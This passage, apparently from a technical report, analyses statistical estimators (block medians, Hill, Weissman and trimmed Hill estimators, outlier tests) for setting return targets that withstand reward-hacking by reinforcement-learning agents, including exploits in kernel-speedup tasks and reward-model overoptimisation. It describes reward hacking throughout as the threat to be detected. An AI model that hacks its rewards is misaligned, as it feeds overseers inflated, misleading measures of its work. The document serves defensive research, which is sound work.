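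Blocking is vulnerable to hacks that are spread across blocks. Nine hacks, three in each of three blocks, break the estimate, compared with eleven for X(90). Labo (2024), in *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, describes the same arithmetic for the remedian, a median of block medians that saves memory on long streams of data. With 25 values in five blocks of five, nine bad values break the remedian if three fall in each of three blocks, while the ordinary median fails only at thirteen.

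*A universal robustification procedure* generalises blocking to any initial estimator and any quantile of the block results. Its proofs assume the worst case, in which every bad value spoils a different block. This is realistic for means, because one hack ruins its block's average and three hacks could break the median of five blocks. The 90th percentile of a block of 20 returns withstands two hacks under some conventions. NumPy's default, however, puts a tenth of the weight on the second-highest return, so two hacks spoil a block and six can break the median.

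The blocks also need to follow the order of the episodes. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) forms its blocks this way, while de Juan and Mazuelas assign values to blocks at random. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which deals with the average of the worst few per cent of losses, has the learner shuffle the data so that no block gets far more than its share of bad values. This suits its setting because it caps the losses, so a few bad values can shift a block's result only slightly. In our example, shuffling would put about eight of the 40 hacks in each of the five blocks and break them all.

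Even with blocks in time order, the target depends on where the hacks fall. If the run of 40 started three episodes later, 17 hacks would fall in one block, 20 in the next and three in a third, and the target would be 10,000. The shortest run that can break the estimate is 26 episodes, with three hacks in one block, 20 in the next and three in the one after.

### Matching the estimator to the hacks

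The estimators also have slightly different target levels, so a comparison of how many hacks each can tolerate should include its typical value in a window without hacks.

| Estimator for a window of 100 | Typical clean value | Fewest hacks that can break it | Shortest run of hacks that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(90) | 3.1 | 11 | 11 |
| 90th percentile after discarding the top ten, X(81) | 2.3 | 20 | 20 |
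| Harrell–Davis | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed Harrell–Davis, D = 0.1 | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Median of 5 blocks of 20 | 2.8 | 9 | 26 |
| Median of 25 blocks of 4 | 2.5 | 13 | 46 |

Against hacks scattered at random, a lower percentile of the whole window is the best choice. If the agent hacks independently in 8 per cent of episodes, X(88) breaks in fewer than 6 per cent of windows, the median of five blocks in 7 per cent, and X(90) in about 18 per cent. X(88) is the fairer comparison for the blocked estimate because both have a clean value of 2.8, which is lower than that of X(90).

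Blocking is better against a single run of hacks. X(88) fails after 13 hacks in a row, half as many as it takes to break the five-block median. More, smaller blocks increase the difference but also lower the target. With 25 blocks of four, each block's 90th percentile is its largest return, and the median of those is about 2.5. *Robust Score Matching* (2025) notes a similar trade-off for a median of block means, which becomes more robust as the number of blocks grows but usually more biased, because it approaches the median of the data. It recommends using enough blocks to comfortably withstand the expected corruption, but not many more.

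If an agent is improving steadily, the median block is often the middle one in time, so a blocked target tends to lag by about 50 episodes. The 90th percentile of the whole window lags less because recent episodes supply more of the high returns.

Akinshin's weighted percentiles reduce the lag by giving older values less weight. The weighted 90th percentile is the return at which the running total of weights, counted from the smallest return, reaches 90 per cent. If an episode's weight halves every 35 episodes, a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each episode, gives about 100, so the estimate is about as precise as one from an ordinary window of 100 episodes. But the latest episodes count almost twice as much as they would in that window, and if the last six were all hacked, they would hold 11 per cent of the weight and set the target. Recency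 weights are therefore a poor choice for an agent that may have just discovered an exploit.

Harrell–Davis is suitable when a designer has already checked the record for hacks and its tails are light enough for averaging to help. The trimmed version can also handle a few hacks that the check missed, if the target is no higher than about the 90th percentile.

Once an agent uses the exploit in every episode, no choice of blocks protects the estimate for long. If the blocks are counted back from the latest episode, the five-block median fails at the 43rd consecutive hack, when the third block gets its third hacked return, whereas X(90) fails at the eleventh.

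## Estimating percentiles beyond the data with extreme value theory

The estimators described so far use returns the agent has already earned, so they can't set a target above the largest one. This isn't a problem for the 90th percentile of 100 returns, but nine in ten windows of that size contain no clean return above the 99.9th percentile. The nearest-rank rule then uses the largest return as its estimate, which is typically around 12 in the running example, although the true percentile is 31.6.

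To estimate a percentile beyond the data, we have to assume something about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, gives us a reason to make one such assumption. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares it to the central limit theorem. Just as averages of very different kinds of data approach the same bell curve, the upper tails of very different distributions approach a single family of curves.

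### The generalised Pareto distribution

Choose a high threshold u and consider only the returns above it. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the amounts by which these returns exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as u moves towards the upper end of the distribution. The theorem has conditions, but most well-known distributions meet them. In symbols,

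P(return > u + y | return > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail.

When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and ξ is its tail index. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the chance reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so no return can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. In the running example, the formula is exact above any threshold, with ξ = 0.5 and σ = u/2.

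Because the hardware limits honest speedups, the true shape for kernels can't be positive. A window of 100 episodes may not show this. Suppose we remove every clean return above 50 from the running example. The largest return in the window is still typically around 12, and a curve fitted to the upper returns still has a shape near 0.5. Extrapolating that curve gives 31.6 for the 99.9th percentile, but the true value is now 26.7. For the 99.99th percentile it gives 100, twice the highest possible return. A designer who knows the limit should cap extrapolated targets there.

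Turning the formula around gives the percentile. If a share p₀ of returns lies below u, then for any p above p₀,

Q(p) ≈ u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))^ξ − 1].

### The Hill and Weissman estimators

For heavy tails there is a simpler method that needs only one fitted number. Take the k largest of n returns and compare each with the next one down, X(n−k). The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, is the average of the logarithms of these ratios:

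ξ̂ = (1/k) × the sum, over the k largest returns, of log(return / X(n−k)).

It works because, in a Pareto tail, each of these log-excesses follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. In that ideal case, the standard deviation of the estimate is ξ/√k (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025, *Adaptive tail index estimation*).

With n = 100 and k = 20, the threshold is X(80), about 2.24 in the running example. The 20 log-excesses add up to about 10, so ξ̂ is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.11. If we used only the top ten returns, the standard error would be 0.16, about the same as the gap between ξ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.67, so ten returns are too few to distinguish a tail exponent of 2 from one of 1.5.

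The Weissman estimate then extends the fitted tail from X(n−k) out to the percentile we want:

Q̂(p) = X(n−k) × (k/(n(1 − p)))^ξ̂.

This is the generalised Pareto formula with σ = ξu. For the 99.9th percentile, n(1 − p) is 0.1, so the ratio in brackets is 200 and the estimate is 2.24 × 200^0.5, or 31.6. On average it is close to the right answer, but any single window may be far off. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) derives the large-sample distribution of the estimate, which implies

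relative standard error ≈ ξ × log(k/(n(1 − p)))/√k.

Here that is 0.5 × 5.3/4.47, or 59 per cent, even without hacking. Errors this large are lopsided, so they are easier to understand as factors. The estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, and in nine out of ten clean windows it falls between about 13 and 90.

Even the 59 per cent figure is rough, because the derivation assumes that √k is much larger than the logarithm, and here it is smaller. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) proves that a condition of this type is necessary for the Weissman estimate to converge to the true percentile as data accumulate.

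Extrapolation saves a lot of data when the tail is Pareto. Estimating the 99.9th percentile with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 25,000 episodes with the ordinary sample percentile, but about 3,600 with the Weissman estimate if it always uses the top fifth of returns.

A few researchers have built tail fits into reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses the generalised Pareto distribution to estimate the average of the worst few per cent of losses, and trains the policy to reduce it. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extends this to neural networks. In a simulated financial hedging task, its policies behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones. The extreme losses in that task come from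 rare market movements, which the policy should prepare for, unlike the returns from an exploit.

### One hack among the top 20

Now suppose a hacked return of 10,000 takes the place of the largest clean return and the other 99 returns stay the same. On average the largest log-excess is about 1.8, which corresponds to a return of 13.5. The hack's log-excess is log(10,000/2.24), or 8.4. The sum rises from 10 to 16.6, ξ̂ rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the estimated 99.9th percentile becomes

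2.24 × 200^0.83 ≈ 182.

A clean episode returns more than 31.6 once in 1,000 attempts, but more than 182 only once in about 33,000. If the hacked episode instead replaces an ordinary old episode in the window, all the large clean returns remain and the estimate is even higher, about 260.

The damage is smaller at lower percentiles because the formula raises a smaller ratio to the power ξ̂. The standard errors below include the noise in X(80).

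| Percentile | True value | Standard error of sample percentile | Standard error of Weissman estimate | Weissman estimate after one hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 3.16 | 15 per cent | 13 per cent | about 4.0 |
| 99th | 10 | 50 per cent | 35 per cent | about 27 |
| 99.9th | 31.6 | no usable estimate | 60 per cent | about 182 |

For a target at the 90th percentile, the Weissman estimate gains very little precision and loses the protection that ranks provide.

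The logarithm reduces the hacked return's effect on the estimate. The generalised Pareto distribution is often fitted without logarithms, by matching the mean and variance of the excesses, and on the same hacked window that gives a 99.9th percentile of about 6,300. But the logarithm doesn't cap the effect. Each tenfold increase in the hacked return adds 0.115 to ξ̂ and multiplies the Weissman estimate by 1.84. A hacked return of a billion would raise the estimate to about 3,800. Any hacked return above about 300,000 would push ξ̂ past 1, which would imply that honest returns have an infinite mean.

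Increasing the number of hacks distorts the estimate more than increasing their size. The estimate is about 1,200 with two returns of 10,000 in the window, about 8,400 with three, and about 62,000 with four. The last estimate is about six times what the exploit returns because the method treats the four hacks as the start of a very heavy tail and extrapolates beyond them.

*Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev, 2018) warns that a few corrupted values at the top can severely bias the Hill estimate, and proposes a version that trims them.

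### Choosing k

Using every return would be best if the whole distribution were exactly Pareto, but real data usually follow a power law only in the upper tail, if at all. A large k includes returns from outside the tail, which biases the estimate, while a small k leaves few returns to average, which makes the estimate noisy.

Suppose the designers in the running example record the improvement over the reference program, so a speedup of 4 counts as 3. This subtracts 1 from every return, which leaves the tail index at 0.5 and lowers the true 99.9th percentile to 30.6. But the Hill estimator depends on ratios between returns, and subtracting 1 changes these ratios, especially for small returns.

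| k | Standard error, original returns | Estimate with 1 subtracted, no hack | Estimate for original returns, one hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87 per cent | about 35 | about 5,400 |
| 10 | 73 per cent | about 41 | about 660 |
| 20 | 59 per cent | about 58 | about 182 |
| 50 | 44 per cent | about 268 | about 72 |

The middle column shows the bias, with an estimate that is nearly right when k is 5 and almost nine times too high when k is 50. In the last column, the hack's effect shrinks as k grows, because it is spread over more returns. A designer worried about hacks would therefore prefer a large k, unless they also doubt that the returns are exactly Pareto, which favours a small one. Fitting σ separately, as in the full generalised Pareto formula, would remove the bias in this example, but would require estimating a second number from the same few returns.

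Analysts traditionally choose k with a Hill plot, which shows ξ̂ for every k. They look for a stretch where the curve levels off and read ξ from there. This can mislead even on clean data. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.8. The Hill estimates were close to 1.8 only for k below 50, but the plot levelled off for k between 200 and 400, at an exponent of about 2.85. An analyst who trusted the level stretch would wrongly conclude that the variance was finite.

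A single enormous hack is recognisable on the plot because ξ̂ keeps falling as k grows. In the hacked window, ξ̂ falls from 1.8 at k = 5 to 1.2 at k = 10, 0.83 at k = 20 and 0.63 at k = 50. A designer who sees this pattern has good reason to look at the largest return before using the estimate.

Statisticians have also tried to automate the choice of k. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (2019) estimates the variance and squared bias at each k and picks the k with the smallest sum. It smooths the bias estimate by averaging Hill estimates over many values of k. However, estimating the bias usually requires further assumptions about how quickly the data approach a power law.

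Lederer and colleagues avoid those assumptions by aiming for a k that is good enough instead of the best one. Their ideal is the largest k at which the bias is no bigger than the random error. They prove that a rule using only the size of the random error, which they can calculate, does about as well as this ideal k would. But the rule considers only values of k at which the random error is below half of ξ. Their simple bound puts this at 56 tail returns or more at 90 per cent confidence. An exact calculation gives a lower number, though 20 would be borderline at best. The window of 100 is therefore too small for the rule to help much.

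There is also the possibility that the tail index is not positive at all. Every log-excess is positive, so the Hill estimator always reports a heavy tail, even for returns with an upper limit. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) describes an alternative, the moments estimator, which works for any sign of ξ. If M is the average squared log-excess, it is

ξ̂ + 1 − ½ × 1/(1 − ξ̂²/M).

For clean Pareto returns, M is 2ξ², so the extra terms cancel and the estimate is again 0.5. After the hack, the estimate is about 1.2, compared with 0.83 for the Hill estimator, because squaring the log-excesses gives the hack more influence.

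### Measurements on reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure tail heaviness in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They used two open models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with these models. They also generated 16,000 short sequences with the language model Llama 2 7B-chat and scored those with Starling. They judged the tails with Hill plots and with probability plots, which compare the sorted scores with those expected from a normal or an exponential distribution.

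The Pythia scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did the Starling scores on text written by Llama, where the Hill plot never levelled off. The Starling scores on random text were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier stood out on the exponential plot. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues judged these results consistent with a light tail and gave more weight to the Llama text, since nobody would train a model that starts from random tokens.

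That judgement seems reasonable, because a Hill estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a heavy tail. The top 5 per cent of a standard normal sample gives about 0.21, and the top 1 per cent gives about 0.13. Reward-model scores also tend to have an arbitrary zero point, and shifting every score by a constant changes the Hill estimate, as subtracting 1 did above.

Random sampling can easily miss a rare exploit, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The sequences they found were very improbable under Llama and had only modest scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they don't rule out that a better search would find a heavy tail.

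*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this worry is hard to dismiss. It studies best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top share δ of answers, the expected quality of the chosen answer differs by at most Nδ times the range of possible quality. A flaw confined to the top thousandth of answers is therefore hard to detect from the quality of the chosen answers until N is in the hundreds.

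Their simulations show the same thing for tail exponents. When the scoring errors had exponents from 2.5 to 6, quality rose with N and then fell within 512 answers. When the exponent was 30, quality was still rising at 512, although their theory implies it must eventually fall back to the average. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers sampled. On real pools of answers, quality seldom fell this way, and only in code generation.

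The same problem affects the Weissman estimate. Suppose one kernel problem in 500 has a reference program so badly written that any honest kernel runs 300 times as fast. The true 99.9th percentile is then 300. But 82 per cent of windows contain no such problem, and in those windows the estimate will be around 31.6, with no sign of the error in the data.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, have since applied a Hill-type estimator to reward-model scores, prompt by prompt. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and they measure how the answers are spread just below the maximum:

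κ̂ = (1/K) × the sum, over the K best answers, of log((1 − next score down)/(1 − score)).

They call a tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many answers score close to 1. κ is a different quantity from the tail index and corresponds to a shape of ξ = −κ in the generalised Pareto formula. Their heavy tails therefore describe bounded scores that cluster near their upper limit.

κ̂ varied widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each. Hsu and colleagues use it to decide how strongly to favour the top-scoring answers, and report better results than with fixed rules. They caution that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be unreliable when the scores have several peaks. A record that mixes clean and hacked returns is likely to have several peaks, because the exploit's returns would form their own.

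These measurements all come from models that were not being trained at the time. Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the tail during training, in their experiment with nonsensical token strings. As the policy learned to exploit the reward model under a KL penalty, the upper tail of its rewards grew heavier than a normal distribution's. The effect was much weaker with the Rényi penalty of order 4. They judged this from averages of exponentials of the reward, not from Hill estimates. Their result suggests that a tail measured before training may be a poor guide to the tail after the policy has found an exploit.

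*On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021) tracked the tail exponent of the policy updates, not the returns, throughout training. In one task, the exponent settled near 1 for a policy that chose actions from a heavy-tailed distribution. For a policy that used a normal distribution, it kept fluctuating because the policy had not yet converged. There seem to be no published Hill estimates for the returns of an agent in training. The nearest substitute is the rough tail exponent of 1.5 we derived from the corrected *CUDA-L1* speedups, but those came from selected programs after training.

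### Estimating a tail while the policy learns

The standard theory assumes that returns are independent and come from one fixed distribution. An agent's returns during training meet neither condition. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the reward function is deterministic, all randomness in the reward comes from the policy, so changing the policy changes the distribution of rewards. Extrapolation has worked better when the model stays fixed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used extreme value theory to predict, from a small set of queries, how a model would respond to the riskiest queries in a much larger set, and its forecasts were often accurate.

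The formula understates the estimate's error when returns are dependent. Suppose the top 20 returns come from five kernels that the agent submitted four times each. These 20 returns contain only as much information about the tail as five independent returns, so the relative standard error of the 99.9th percentile is about 118 per cent instead of 59 per cent.

If the agent improves so that all its returns grow in the same proportion, the return distribution changes but its tail index stays the same. *EVIboost for the Estimation of Extreme Value Index under Heterogeneous Extremes* (2022) describes earlier work showing that a variant of the Hill estimator behaves much as usual in a similar setting, where the distribution varies but the index is constant. Estimation is much harder when the index varies from one observation to the next, and according to *EVIboost*, there were no known theoretical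 results for this case.

Suppose the agent's clean returns double halfway through the window. Above a return of 2, the tail function of the whole window is 2.5/x², which still has an exponent of 2, so the Hill estimate is still about 0.5. The Weissman estimate is about 50, which is below the current policy's 99.9th percentile of 63 because the threshold X(80) mixes old returns with new ones. Taking the threshold from only the last 50 episodes fixes this, since their 80th percentile is about 4.47 and 4.47 × 200^0.5 is about 63.

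*Time-Varying Tails* (2026) develops this idea into a smoothed Hill estimator, which compares each observation with a threshold estimated from its own period. The paper proves that, in large samples, smooth changes of scale have no first-order effect on the estimated index.

*Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) checks whether the index is stable by splitting a record into equal periods and comparing their Hill plots. In its data, the two halves looked similar, but estimates for the four quarters ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9. This check needs a long record. If we split a window of 100 returns in half and used the top ten from each half, a change in ξ from 0.33 to 0.67 would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

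A workable compromise is to estimate the index from a long record and the threshold from a short one. With 1,000 episodes in ten blocks of 100, we could compute the log-excesses of the top 20 returns in each block over that block's X(80), average all 200, and apply the result to the latest X(80). If the index is constant and the returns are independent, the relative standard error for the 99.9th percentile falls from about 60 per cent to about 21 per cent.

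The longer record also reduces the effect of an isolated hack. One return of 10,000 among the 200 raises the estimate from 31.6 to only about 38. But if the agent hacks once in every 100 episodes, each block contains a hack, and the estimate goes back up to about 182.

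## Tail estimates that leave out the largest returns

One hacked return of 10,000 raised the Weissman estimate of the 99.9th percentile from 31.6 to about 182. One remedy is to fit the tail without the largest return. Discarding large returns only lowered a sample percentile, but a fitted tail can correct for the discarded returns, because we can estimate roughly how large they should have been from the returns just below the cut.

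### The trimmed Hill estimator

The Hill estimate is the average log-excess of the k largest of n returns over the next one down, X(n−k). Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2017), in *Trimming the Hill estimator*, discard the k0 largest and estimate the tail index as

ξ̂(k0) = [(k0 + 1) × log(X(n−k0)/X(n−k)) + the sum of log(return/X(n−k)) over the next k − k0 − 1 returns] / (k − k0).

The largest remaining return, X(n−k0), gets a weight of (k0 + 1)/(k − k0). It counts once for itself and once for each discarded return, as if we knew only that the discarded returns were at least as large.

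The gaps between neighbouring returns show why this weight is right. Let

V(j) = j × log(j-th largest return / next one down).

In a Pareto tail the gaps get wider towards the top, and multiplying by j exactly cancels this, so V(1) to V(k) are independent and exponential with mean ξ. Bhattacharya and Beirlant (2019), in *Outlier detection and a tail-adjusted boxplot based on extreme value theory*, write the Hill estimate as the average of all k values. The trimmed version averages only V(k0+1) to V(k), which don't involve the discarded returns.

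Weighting the remaining log-excesses equally would make the estimate too low, because it leaves the largest ones out of the average without compensating for them. In a typical clean window of the running example with k = 20, dropping the largest return and averaging the other 19 log-excesses gives 0.43 instead of 0.5, and the estimated 99.9th percentile is about 22. Dropping the five largest returns and averaging the other 15 log-excesses gives 0.28.

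The standard error of the trimmed estimate is ξ/√(k − k0), because the estimate averages k − k0 independent terms. Dropping the largest of twenty returns raises it by 2.6 per cent, and dropping the five largest raises it by 15 per cent.

No other unbiased estimator could do much better with the same data. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that any unbiased estimator that ignores the k0 largest of n Pareto returns has a variance of at least ξ²/(n − k0). With k = n − 1, their estimator has a variance of ξ²/(n − k0 − 1), which is about 1 per cent above the bound when n is 100 and k0 is 1. This result assumes that the whole distribution is Pareto. When only the upper tail is Pareto, they prove that their estimator converges as fast as any can, if k0 is a small share of k.

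### What the hacked return replaced

All of this assumes that the corrupted values replaced large clean ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues simulate outliers this way, by inflating the largest values of a clean sample. But if an agent finds an exploit in a random episode, that episode would probably have had an ordinary return otherwise. In that case the large clean returns are all still in the window, ranked just below the hacked one, so none are missing from the tail.

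The table below gives the estimates for returns of 10,000 in a typical window, with k = 20 and a true tail index of 0.5. The estimates in the last two columns leave out all the hacked returns and no others.

| Hacked returns in the window | No trimming | Equal weights | Trimmed Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, replacing the largest clean return | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| One, replacing a random clean return | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
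| Five, replacing the five largest clean returns | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Five, replacing random clean returns | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

If hacks occur at random and the designer discards only hacks, equal weights are correct, and the trimmed Hill estimator counts the best clean return too many times. With one hack, its estimate of the 99.9th percentile is about 52. If the discarded returns were clean, the trimmed Hill estimator is correct. A designer who doesn't know whether the discarded returns were hacks can compute both estimates, which are fairly close when k0 is 1 but not when it is 5.

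### Choosing how many returns to discard

The 2017 paper suggests plotting ξ̂(k0) against k0 with k fixed, which it calls a trimmed Hill plot. On clean data the plot is level apart from noise, and outliers bend its left end. When a hack has replaced the largest return in the running example, the plot falls from 0.83 at k0 = 0 to 0.50 at k0 = 1 and stays near 0.50.

To choose k0 automatically, Bhattacharya and colleagues use the ratios

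T(k0) = [V(k0+2) + … + V(k)] / [V(k0+1) + … + V(k)].

If the largest remaining return is far above the next one down, V(k0+1) is large and the ratio is small. The tail index cancels, so the test doesn't need to know it. For Pareto returns, T(k0) follows a Beta distribution with parameters k − k0 − 1 and 1, which means that

P(T(k0) ≤ t) = t^(k − k0 − 1).

The ratios are independent of one another. T(k0) also ignores the k0 largest returns, so hacks among them can't distort it.

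In the running example with k = 20, the second-largest return is typically about 8.2, and V(2) to V(20) add up to about 9.5. If the largest return is a hack of 10,000, V(1) is log(10,000/8.2), or 7.1, and the ratio T(0) is 9.5/16.6 = 0.572. Clean Pareto returns would produce a gap that wide with probability 0.572^19, or about 0.00002. If the hack returned 30, V(1) would be 1.3, the ratio would be 0.88, and clean returns would produce a gap that wide with probability about 0.09.

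The procedure starts with k0 near k and works down to zero. It stops at the first ratio that is too extreme and discards the corresponding return and all larger ones. Each test has a strict threshold to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. With the recommended settings and k = 20, the test on the largest return flags probabilities below 0.0044. It flags the hack of 10,000 but not the hack of 30. A single hack would have to return about 190 to be flagged.

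When there are several hacks, the result can depend on whether the test starts from the largest return or works up from below. Suppose the two largest returns are hacks of 10,000 and 9,000. A test that starts from the top compares them with each other first, and their ratio of 1.1 looks ordinary. But a test that works up from below compares 9,000 with a clean return of about 6.4 and gets a probability of about 3 in 100 million.

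The test also flags a return that is unusually close to the next largest. Bhattacharya and Beirlant found that this can falsely identify outliers. In rainfall records from Chamonix, their method flagged the two largest values because the second and third were almost equal. When they added slightly more random noise to the data, the flags disappeared.

### Simulations and soil samples

Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the test had false-alarm rates of about 4 to 6 per cent for three heavy-tailed distributions when the data contained no outliers. The test counted large outliers more accurately than small ones. To create outliers, the researchers took samples of 500 Pareto values with ξ = 2 and multiplied the distance between each of the ten largest values and the eleventh by a factor C. The test found an average of 10.03 outliers with C = 1,000 and 9.57 with C = 100. With C = 10, it found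 only 3.86, and the count varied widely from sample to sample. Factors of ten are common between the top values when ξ is 2, so these smaller outliers looked like ordinary random variation.

Moderate outliers also reduce the estimate's accuracy the most. For samples of 100 Pareto values with ξ = 1 and ten outliers, the 2017 paper compares the automatic method with a trimmed Hill estimator given the true k0. The automatic method was 93 per cent as efficient when C was 2, 57 per cent when C was 10 and 95 per cent when C was 100. Small outliers cause little bias and the test detects large ones, but moderate ones can bias the estimate without being detected. The method did worse on a Burr distribution, which approaches a power law slowly, with an efficiency of 33 per cent for C = 10 and 37 per cent for C = 100.

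The best-known real example is a set of 420 measurements of calcium in soil from the Condroz region of Belgium. With k = 85, the test flags six values as outliers, while an ordinary boxplot flags 24. Including the six makes the tail look much heavier, while dropping them and weighting the remaining values equally makes it look much lighter. Bhattacharya and Beirlant report that the six came from communities at the boundary of the region, so they probably belong to a different population.

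The number of outliers found can depend heavily on k. For rainfall at another French station, Uzein, Bhattacharya and Beirlant found 13 outliers with k = 64 and none with k = 124. They attribute the difference to the larger k, which includes values from outside the Pareto tail. A designer should therefore try several values of k before trusting a flag.

### Other robust estimators

*Robust and Efficient Estimation of the Tail Index of a Single-Parameter Pareto* (Brazauskas and Serfling, 2000) proposes a generalised median, which aims to estimate the tail index without letting a few bad values ruin the result. The maximum likelihood estimate is efficient but not robust to such values. The generalised median computes an estimate from every subset of a given size and takes the median of the results. Larger subsets use the data more efficiently but are more likely to contain an outlier. The method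 is 78 per cent as efficient as maximum likelihood with subsets of two, and 94 per cent with subsets of five.

An extreme hack spoils every subset that contains it, and the median fails once more than half the subsets are spoiled. This happens when about 29 per cent of returns are hacked for subsets of two, and about 13 per cent for subsets of five. Simulations by Bhattacharya and colleagues, using samples of 100, are consistent with this. The 94 per cent version (subsets of five) had broken down at 15 outliers, and the 78 per cent version (subsets of two) did badly at 30. The error of their own estimator grew only slowly, because it set k0 from the data. The generalised median did better in one case, when C = 10 and the test mostly missed the outliers.

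Brazauskas and Serfling's *Favorable Estimators for Fitting Pareto Models* also describes estimators based on a trimmed mean. These share the weakness of any method that trims a fixed amount. When the 2017 paper fixed the trimmed Hill estimator at 94 per cent efficiency, the estimator discarded about 6 per cent of the values. It outperformed its rivals when 5 per cent of the data were contaminated, but did worse than they did when 10 per cent were.

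*Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (2025) presents a newer method for records where some values are known only to exceed a limit. According to the paper, the tail index loses its clear meaning if contamination also changes which values reach the limit.

### When someone has already removed the largest values

A benchmark that rejects suspicious submissions may leave them out of its published results. Anyone who fits a tail to those results then has a sample with an unknown number of large values missing. Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, study this problem. If m values are missing and the analyst applies the ordinary Hill estimator to the r largest that remain, the estimate is on average about

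ξ × [1 − (m/r) × log(1 + r/m)].

This rises steadily with r, so the Hill plot climbs smoothly and has no level stretch to read ξ from. *Layered Hill estimator for extreme data in clusters* (2024) notes that missing extremes can cause this pattern in records of natural disasters. Zou and colleagues use the shape of the curve to estimate m and the tail exponent together.

They checked the method by removing more of the largest values themselves. From the 5,000 largest follower counts on the social network Google+, they estimated that about 150 larger ones were missing. After they deleted the top 400, the estimate rose to about 550, as it should, and the tail exponent stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

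In principle, a designer could use this to check whether a hack filter also removed the best honest work, which should raise the estimate of m. If the filter removed only hacks that occurred at random, the remaining returns are an ordinary clean sample and the estimate should be close to zero. A window of 100 is probably too small for this check. Even for 500 exponential values with none missing, estimates of m ranged from 0 to 3.6, so one or two missing returns would be hard to detect.

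### Testing the method against exploits

An exploit that gives about the same return each time puts a cluster of hacks in the window. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) simulates this case with samples of 45 exponential values and five outliers close to 5. Because the logarithm of a Pareto return is exponential, this is equivalent to a window of 50 in the running example with five hacks that each return about 12. The paper also simulates a single outlier, equivalent to one hack that returns about 33.

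| Method | Samples flagged with no outliers | One outlier | Cluster of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from the largest value down | 10 per cent | 64 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Testing from below, up to the largest value | 11 per cent | 30 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Fitting a separate bell curve to the outliers | 14 per cent | 9 per cent | 95 per cent |

Testing from the largest return down flagged the clusters less often than it flagged clean samples, because the hacked returns masked one another. Testing upward, as Bhattacharya and colleagues do, found most clusters but fewer single outliers than testing downward. Testing upward is therefore the better choice for a designer who expects a repeatable exploit.

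A cluster of hacks can be easier to detect than one larger hack. If five hacked returns of 12 replace the five largest returns in a typical window of 100, V(5) is 5 × log(12/4.3), or 5.1. The probability is about 0.0004, low enough to flag the cluster, although a single hack of 30 was not flagged. If the five hacks replace random episodes instead, the window typically still has clean returns of about 13 and 8. The gap below the cluster is then much smaller, the probability is about 0.08, and the hacks are not flagged.

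When hacks at random positions are large enough to stand out, the test tends to discard too many returns. With five hacked returns of 10,000 in the window, it also flags the best clean return about 10 per cent of the time, although the nominal rate is about 0.2 per cent. This happens because the test assumes that the outliers replaced the five largest returns, which would leave the returns below them close together.

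The test also needs clean returns to compare the hacks with. With k = 20, it can detect up to 18 hacked returns of 10,000 in a typical window, but 19 would leave only one clean gap for comparison. *CUDA-L1* reports a hacked share of 32.8 per cent. At that share, hacks could fill the top 20 ranks and the threshold below them, so the test would compare hacked returns only with each other.

If the window contains only one undetected hack, the harm is limited. A hacked return of 30 raises the estimated 99.9th percentile from 31.6 to about 39, and a hacked return of 190, about the largest that can go undetected, raises it to about 64.

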